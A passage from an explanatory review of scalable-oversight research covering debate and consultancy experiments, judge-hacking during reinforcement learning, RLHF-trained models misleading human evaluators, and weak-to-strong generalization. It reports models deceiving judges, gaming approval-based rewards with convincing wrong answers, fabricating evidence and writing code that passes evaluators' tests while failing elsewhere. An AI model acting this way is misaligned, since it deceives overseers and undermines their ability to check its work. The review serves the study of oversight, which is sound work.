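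Debates were shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could believe a debater's claim if the opponent failed to refute it, whereas a consultant had to support every claim with quotations. The judges' mistakes fit this account. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had not used the evidence well (46% of mistakes). In another 33%, the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could reply.

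Michael and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign, since more skilled debaters should miss less evidence. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and the humans who argued dishonestly may not have found the best ways to deceive.

The judges did less well when scored on their confidence than their accuracy would suggest. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always claimed exactly 84% confidence would have scored about −0.63, or around −0.75 after the deduction for extra rounds. Overconfidence therefore offset some of the debate judges' gain from accuracy, and the consultancy judges would have scored better by always saying 50%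 and stopping at once.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, so an opponent had little to expose. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

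### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from judges but tried to make the model debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Consultants could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

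The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These 21 gave 953 judgments on 47 questions, and were right after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

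The 953 judgments come from the same few people and questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent judgments would. But the researchers had also run several smaller experiments on other questions, with different prompts and models. In every experiment, accuracy in debates with finished transcripts was between 86% and 92%, and debate always beat consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

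1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Calculating the ratings requires only the judges' choices, not an answer key. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. More persuasive models were better at arguing for either side, but they gained more when arguing for the correct answer. Consultants gained more when defending the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell. If this held in general, debate would become more reliable as models improved, while questioning a single model would become less reliable.

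There is less evidence from human judges. In another 519 judgments, people judged debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60), compared with GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141) in the main test. People were less accurate with the weaker debaters, as expected. But results for the two weaker models were very similar, although their ratings imply that Claude 2.1 should beat GPT-3.5 in 69% of debates. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models are persuaded by different things. The questions also differed from those in the main test, so the human results support the trend only weakly.

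### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject that provokes stronger feelings and more disagreement than the plot of a science-fiction story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, and used 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges had only their own knowledge and what GPT-4o told them.

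Judges answered the question before and after each session. Over 448 debates their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and over 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The 10-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates but 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better at correcting mistakes. Among judges who were initially confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are relevant to Irving and Askell's worry that debate might amplify a judge's biases.

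In the study's main comparison, debate led consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics. The lead for skeptics was not significant (p = 0.2). Neither was the difference in benefit between the two groups (p = 0.13), so it may be due to chance. The skeptics may have held mistaken views about the pandemic, but before the debates they judged these claims almost as accurately as the mainstream judges did (62.0% versus 64.2%).

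Judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively. Reporting 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates and did worse after consultancies.

### Quotations can be checked, expertise cannot be quoted

In the two studies with hidden stories, the judges could have understood the missing text and only needed someone to show them the right part of it. One quoted sentence can settle a question about the story, and software can guarantee that the quote appears in the text.

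A gap in knowledge or reasoning is different, because the judge may see all the evidence and not know what it means. Two debaters who disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour can both point to the shadow. A radiologist may recognise it from the thousands of scans they have seen, but they can't quote those scans to the judge, who can't check that this one resembles them. Michael and colleagues raise this problem for any knowledge that comes from many examples, including expert intuition, a feel for a language and practical know-how. Their debaters could settle a question by revealing a few per cent of a story, but it is not clear what a debater could reveal to settle a question that depends on this kind of knowledge.

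Long arguments can also make debates hard to judge. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems in which the dishonest side built an argument with many steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the faulty step. A judge who cannot follow the physics then has little basis for a decision. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, where debaters could quote from a text.

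Several results suggest that the success with hidden stories depends heavily on quotations. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, extracts from the story helped judges and arguments did not. When Khan and colleagues varied what debaters could say to a GPT-4-Turbo judge, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of the human judges who gave feedback, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

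Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a text hidden from the judge. Claude 2, as the judge, did no better on MMLU exam questions after reading debates between GPT-4 models than when it answered directly. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. These were informal trials with models that are now old. The researchers thought the judge's limited reasoning was the main obstacle, so a person might have done better.

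The two kinds of gap aren't entirely distinct, because people can test some expert claims that they could not have come up with themselves. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters could use simulators in mathematics and experimental data in physics. Similarly, a judge can run a program without being able to write one. Results from experiments with hidden texts are most likely to carry over to work where claims can be tested in these ways. We can learn much less from them about judging a research plan or a diagnosis, where the dispute is often about how to weigh evidence that both sides accept.

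Rahman and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which debaters had sources to cite but judges still had to interpret the evidence. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in their study, while in Khan and colleagues' study judges were 28 points more accurate with debate than with no help. The tasks and models differed too much to attribute this difference to the kind of gap, but the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what debate can do when a quotation doesn't settle the question.

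### A consultant who is wrong half the time

The early experiments compared debate with reading the source under time pressure, and debate did not help. The three later studies compared it with assigned consultancy, and debate did better, except when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023. Some of debate's success in the later studies comes from the choice of consultancy as the baseline.

A debate differs from a consultancy in two ways, because the judge hears both sides and the two sides answer each other. Double consultancy separates these effects by giving the judge a case for each answer from consultants who never respond to one another. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the results for a model judge:

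| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of debate's 9-point lead over a single consultant, and refutation, which is supposed to make debate work, adds 0.3 points. On the harder questions, hearing both sides accounts for more than half of the lead, and refutation adds 3.7 points. The three later human studies didn't include double consultancy, where the judge hears both sides but neither replies to the other, so they can't show how much of the benefit they found came from the debaters' replies.

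The other problem is the deference baseline, the accuracy judges would get by always agreeing with the consultant. It is only 50% with an assigned consultant but much higher with a good model. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Their judges were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and in 37% of those where it was wrong. If a consultant is right with probability *q* and judges respond the same way, their accuracy will be 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*).

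| How often the consultant is right | Judges after consultancy | Always accepting its answer | Judges after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

Debate leads consultancy by 9 points in the first row and trails it by 9 in the last, although nothing about the debates has changed. The calculation is rough because judges who knew that a consultant was usually right would presumably trust it more, which would raise their accuracy in the lower rows but also make them accept more of its errors.

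Even the best human result, 88% accuracy from judging GPT-4-Turbo's debates, was below the 92.5% that GPT-4-Turbo scored on Khan and colleagues' questions when it could read the stories. People would have done better by accepting its answers. Pooling the votes of up to six judges raised accuracy to 95–98%, but on 47 questions, the difference between 92.5% and 98% is only two or three answers.

The comparison with an assigned consultant still has some value. A model that lied only when it mattered most could have an excellent record, and the results of Michael and colleagues bear on how judges cope with deception. Recchia and colleagues add that an even split gives an experiment as much data on wrong answers as on right ones. But such an experiment omits the effect of knowing that a model is usually right, which may be the main reason people miss its mistakes. An opponent is also rare in practice,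 since users typically review one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

A more demanding test would compare debate with open consultancy, where the model chooses its own side. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy, and no study up to late 2026 appears to have done so. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. However, all the consultants in that study were assigned a side, and several weaker models scored at least 84% on the same material before reading any debate.

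## Weak models standing in for human overseers

Studies with human judges are slow and small. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people, at average rates of £10 to £20 an hour, and obtained 507 usable judgments. Only 92 of these came from the main debate condition, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers also collected more than 75,000 judgments from language models.

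Using models as overseers also lets experimenters adjust the capability gap. They can keep the debaters the same and swap in a weaker judge, or give the debaters a document or calculator that the judge doesn't have. AI companies also use models this way. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak model stands in for humans, and a strong model stands in for the much more capable systems that humans may one day have to oversee.

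Some future overseers will be models, and results from experiments with model judges apply fairly directly to them. Applying those results to people takes more assumptions. Most experiments compare two protocols, so a model judge doesn't have to be as accurate as a person. But the protocol that works better for the model also has to work better for people, and it might not. Khan and colleagues found that people and models are persuaded by different things. A model judge has also read much of the same text as the debaters, so it may already know facts that a person would learn only from the debate.

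Model training could bias the results in either direction. Kenton and colleagues suspect that it prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates, which would make debate look worse than it is. Their debaters' training also encouraged honesty, which may have handicapped the one arguing for the wrong answer and made debate look better.

### With and without hidden information

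In all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the judge chose between two answers. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the human experiments with hidden stories. Five hid nothing and covered exam questions, hard science questions, common misconceptions, logic puzzles and programs that solve school mathematics problems. The last task used images that the judge and debaters could all see. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models judged.

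Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The harder comparison was with the judge answering alone:

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro (similar ability) | Better | GPT-3.5 better (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro not clearly different (p = 0.1) |
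| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it. Even weak judges did worse when they read a debate about the article instead.

The tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge are closer to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. The two judges of intermediate strength are the most informative, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. This suggests that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four models and one modest p-value among several comparisons.

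The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made its own logical error, and the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Telling judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. A careful person working on paper might have done better on these puzzles, so using model judges here could lead researchers to underestimate how much debate helps people.

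Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which side to argue. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the same choice, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones, so debate didn't always improve overall accuracy. On the tasks with a hidden article, where the consultant was usually right, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate as a source of training rewards because it is less likely to reinforce the stronger model's mistakes.

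### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at tasks in which no information is hidden from the judge, using newer models and a format in which no model has to argue for an answer it rates as false. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same but has no critic. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples.

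The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models. The table gives the change in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
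| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

On the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right solutions as before.

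In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who had seen only the solution. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since it was 8.5 points for the Qwen pair that gained and 13.2 points for the Qwen pair that didn't. A model can be much better than its judge at solving problems without being any better at checking a particular answer, and it helps the judge only if it is better at checking.

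Judges in the successful pairs also usually tested the critic's objection themselves, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program, while judges in the other two pairs tended to summarise what each side had said. Reviewers found that gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. People may do something similar, since seeing an AI's answer first seemed to replace some of their own judgment in the confirmation-bias experiments described earlier.

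Elasky and colleagues present their rule as a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable.

Another limitation is that the critics always argued for what they believed. Judges who benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as judging. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can use a better adviser, but not that it could cope with a dishonest one. A single critique produced the whole gain, and adding rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases.

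### People and models judging the same debates

None of these experiments can show whether people would have responded the same way. Carro and colleagues tested this by giving people and models the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn. The human and model judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

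The researchers also asked people about each topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges started with a false general belief. This let the researchers count how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

The rise in human accuracy mentioned earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, came from the 92 people in the main debate condition (p = .028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant with an assigned side, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Consultancy corrected a slightly larger share of the people who started out wrong, 16 of 39 compared with 19 of 54 for debate. But 18 of the 41 people who started out right switched to a wrong answer after consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after debate. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern with claims about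 COVID-19.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, and their final scores could easily differ by chance. Two other groups also read debates on their own before discussing them with others. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was statistically significant. Across all 324 people, scores rose about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

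Eight models judged the same debates. The next table shows results for the five largest when they were given no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates at which judges changed their answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (main debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
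| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = .068), and its accuracy also dropped after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

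### The difference in starting points

The title of the study suggests that people can use debates to correct themselves and weaker models can't. But the models began with far more right answers, and that alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose a judge starts with accuracy *p*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and loses a share *l* of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

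(1 − *p*)*c* − *pl*.

At the human rates of 35% and 11%, a judge's accuracy rises only if it starts below about 77%. People who started at Claude Sonnet 4's 85.3% and changed their minds at those rates would have fallen to about 81.5%. A judge that started where people did but had GPT-5.2's rates would have risen to about 66%, a larger gain than people made.

This calculation is rough. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than the ones people get wrong, so its correction rate might change if its starting accuracy were lower. The model rates are also based on few wrong answers, 30 for GPT-5.2 and 28 for Claude Sonnet 4, and each statement pair appeared twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. Still, the table gives little reason to think that people are better than GPT-5.2 or the Gemini models at learning from a debate.

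Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by writing a true or false general belief into the models' instructions. This lowered average starting accuracy to 50% to 54%, but the two groups of models started further apart than the two groups of people. Models given the false belief started at 4% to 18% and models given the true one at 86% to 99%, compared with 20% and 62% for people. Models given the false belief then corrected 4% to 26% of their wrong answers, while people with a false belief corrected 36%.

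This supports the title's claim better than the first comparison. But models were instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that stuck to its false belief may have been following the first instruction. The results also changed a lot with the instructions. GPT-5.2 was the only model to improve significantly without an assigned belief, but it was the worst at correcting a false belief it had been assigned.

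The three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B) all became less accurate after debates, though only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. They tended to favour whichever argument came first. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, which keeps this bias from favouring one side on average, but order still affects the judge's decisions when only the arguments should.

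These small models also show why a single scale of ability may not capture the gap. They knew more about the topics than the people, starting at 68% to 74%, but were much worse at weighing the two arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn what the judge already believes. That would explain why results for people and models are more similar when the information is hidden from the judge, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where both gained from debates about a story they hadn't read.

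Safeguards added to debate may not carry over from people to models either. The majority vote of three people was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, the figure rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. Keeping only the post-debate judgments that people made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 also raised their accuracy, from 61% to 74%. Models with a false belief tended to be less confident when they were right, so the same filter would have tended to discard their correct answers.

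On tasks where no information is hidden, a result from one model judge does not reliably predict what people would do, because model judges disagree with each other about whether debate helps. A more informative comparison would use facts that neither the people nor the models know, so that both would start near 50% without being assigned beliefs.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Unlike judge accuracy, the agent score difference from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* doesn't depend on how often the overseen model happens to tell the truth. To calculate it, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery run each protocol twice on the same question. In one run the AI system argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for the false one. If the judge ends up giving the system's answer a probability of *p*(true) in the first run and *p*(false) in the second, the agent score difference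 is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one because they come from separate conversations. A positive score means a system does better by telling the truth than by lying.

A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0. This score can also disagree with accuracy. Suppose that under one protocol a judge gives true answers a probability of 0.95 and false ones 0.90, and that under another the judge gives them 0.70 and 0.30. If the model tells the truth 95% of the time, the first judge gives the right answer an average probability of 0.91 and the second only 0.70. But the agent score difference is 0.05 for the first protocol and 0.85 for the second, so a model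 trained under the first would have almost no incentive to stay honest.

When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the transcript is the same whichever side the system is on. The two probabilities then add up to one, and the score depends only on how much the judge favours the truth. Consultancy lacks this symmetry, so Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate and consultancy by judge accuracy.

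The researchers tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and, in some runs, a calculator that only the stronger model could use. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than a baseline in which the judge answered alone and rewarded the system for agreeing with that answer, which suggests that the conversation gave the consultant a chance to mislead. More persuasive systems got a larger reward for honesty in debates but not in consultancies. The researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration.

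The score also depends on how well a model can argue for false answers when instructed to. If current models do this badly, honesty will appear to have a larger advantage than it would with a system that had learned to deceive.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

Accuracy and the agent score difference both depend only on the judge's verdict. A judge can reject a flawed solution because of a mistake that isn't there and still be marked correct. An overseer who does this often is relying on something other than the flaw, such as clumsy writing, and may fail when a better model writes well.

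*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of long solutions to hard problems. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth is a mixed set covering law, surgery and Lojban. Experts labelled each solution as correct or flawed, and for most of the flawed ones they recorded where the error was or what was wrong. Researchers can therefore score an overseer on whether it finds the actual error as well as on its verdict.

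A model's score for judging whether solutions are correct doesn't always predict its score for identifying errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model on this dataset found the experts' error in 69% of flawed solutions. The hardest test used arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. An overseer who checks only whether the conclusion seems right would miss most of these flawed arguments. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of them, and human experts in 26%.

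Labels like these could also help identify why a protocol fails on harder questions. If debate becomes less accurate as questions get harder, the judges may just be making more random mistakes, which would weaken the training signal without rewarding dishonesty. Or debaters on both sides may be using bad arguments because those now win. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the debates with the experts' notes would show whether the winning debater had found the real flaw.

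In the 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues give an example of how the second problem could arise. A model asked to predict the next word in a document may have a good guess that rests on thousands of patterns it can't put into words. If another word is easier to defend, debate rewards the model for choosing that word.

The datasets suit sandwiching experiments with models in all the roles. On several of them, Llama 3.3 70B was clearly weaker than a second model, which was weaker than the best model or the human experts. A researcher could have Llama oversee the second model and use the expert labels to check the result. These pairings will soon be outdated, since the models are from 2024 and 2025 and the best of them already matched or beat the expert baselines on most of the datasets.

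The labels also have weaknesses. Experts often disagreed about what was wrong with a solution. On the medical questions, a single clinician matched the recorded error 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. Another language model graded whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and its grades may have favored some styles of explanation. People, or models acting on instructions, planted some of the flaws, and a system that had learned to deceive its overseer might make very different ones.

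## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgments

The experiments described so far measured how well an overseer judges a given set of answers. Rewarding a model for the overseer's approval shifts its answers toward whatever the overseer approves, so the overseer soon has to judge different answers from those used to measure its accuracy.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The judge approves 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 93% of the approved answers are right. If the model then trained on the judge's approval and learned to answer every question correctly, it would get approval 90% of the time, assuming the judge kept making errors at the same rate. If it instead learned to give only wrong answers like the 4 the judge approved, it would get approval every time. The 10% false-approval rate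 would no longer apply, because it was an average over the wrong answers the model gave before training.

The reward doesn't favour convincing wrong answers over right answers that the judge recognises, since both can earn full approval. Which kind the model learns to give probably varies from question to question. If it can learn the right answer to 70 out of 100 questions and can find only a convincing wrong answer to the other 30, it will end up with 100% approval and 70% accuracy. Approval can't go above 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most 100% minus the accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses a bound of this form to predict which settings are vulnerable. Exploitation of the judge therefore hardly shows on tasks that the model still nearly always gets right. Zhou found the same pattern without any training, by generating many answers and keeping the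 one that the judge rated highest.

### Approval without accuracy

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the worked example. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score came from another language model, which read the problem and the solution and judged, without an answer key, whether the final answer was correct. The table shows results on 200 problems kept out of training for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained for 150 steps under each of four judges.

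| Judge | Answers the judge approves, before and after | Answers that are right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

The last row is almost the extreme case, with full approval and almost no accuracy. In the first row, the judge may not have caused the lack of progress, since this small model also didn't detectably improve when Wang rewarded it using the true answers. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points when trained on the true answers. When it was trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge instead, the judge's approval of its answers rose from 66% to 78%, but its accuracy was 61% both before and after training.

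The answers that fooled the strongest judge looked like ordinary solutions. The judge approved one in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's randomly sampled answers became 23 points more accurate in 50 training steps. But when Wang had the model give its single most likely answer each time, accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The model had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. This also happened early in training when the reward was based on the true answers, so it is a feature of short training runs rather than a sign of cheating, but it could easily be mistaken for learning.

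Wang also tested whether the capability gap determines how quickly a model learns to fool its judge. In all but one of the 12 pairings the judge was at least as large as the model, so the gap here is the judge's lead. In one pairing with a larger lead, half of the wrong answers that the judge would once have rejected were getting through after about 26 steps. In a pairing with a smaller lead but a better judge, this took about 90 steps. How much the model eventually fooled the judge also correlated more strongly with the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69) than with its lead over the model (−0.30). Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one had a judge smaller than the model, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a judge of a given quality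 becomes safer just because the model it oversees is weaker.

### Human evaluators after feedback training

Models can also learn to fool people, even when no person takes part in the training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then had people evaluate the models' outputs from before and after training.

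The question-answering task used stories from QuALITY, with two possible answers per question. One reward came from a model of how people had judged similar answers and arguments, and another from a model of people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This crude reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per story question and could read the text, while ten students had ten minutes per program.

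| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models barely got better at either task. The false-approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on which questions it learned to answer. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

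The trained models defended wrong answers about stories with selective or invented evidence and with arguments containing subtle causal errors. Their programs made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, were harder to read, and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing on other inputs. The models had not been asked to do any of this. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance on them, although it had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

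Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more, and these models are small and old. But the experiment shows that a model that learns to fool an automatic stand-in for human evaluators can also fool real people, which experiments with model judges can't show.

### Performance gap recovered

A weak supervisor can also provide labels for a stronger model to imitate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on true labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They separately trained the larger model on true labels to estimate the best score it could reach, called the strong ceiling.

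They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. PGR doesn't measure how good the ceiling is. In this example, a student with a PGR of 0.8 would still get 24% of questions wrong. PGR is also very sensitive to noise when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If they are 60% and 62%, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

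Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, a model from the GPT-4 family supervised by one at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap, probably because the large model already understood the task well from its earlier training and the labels only had to indicate which task was wanted. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, although the training rewarded copying.

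Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, helped when the capability gap was large. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

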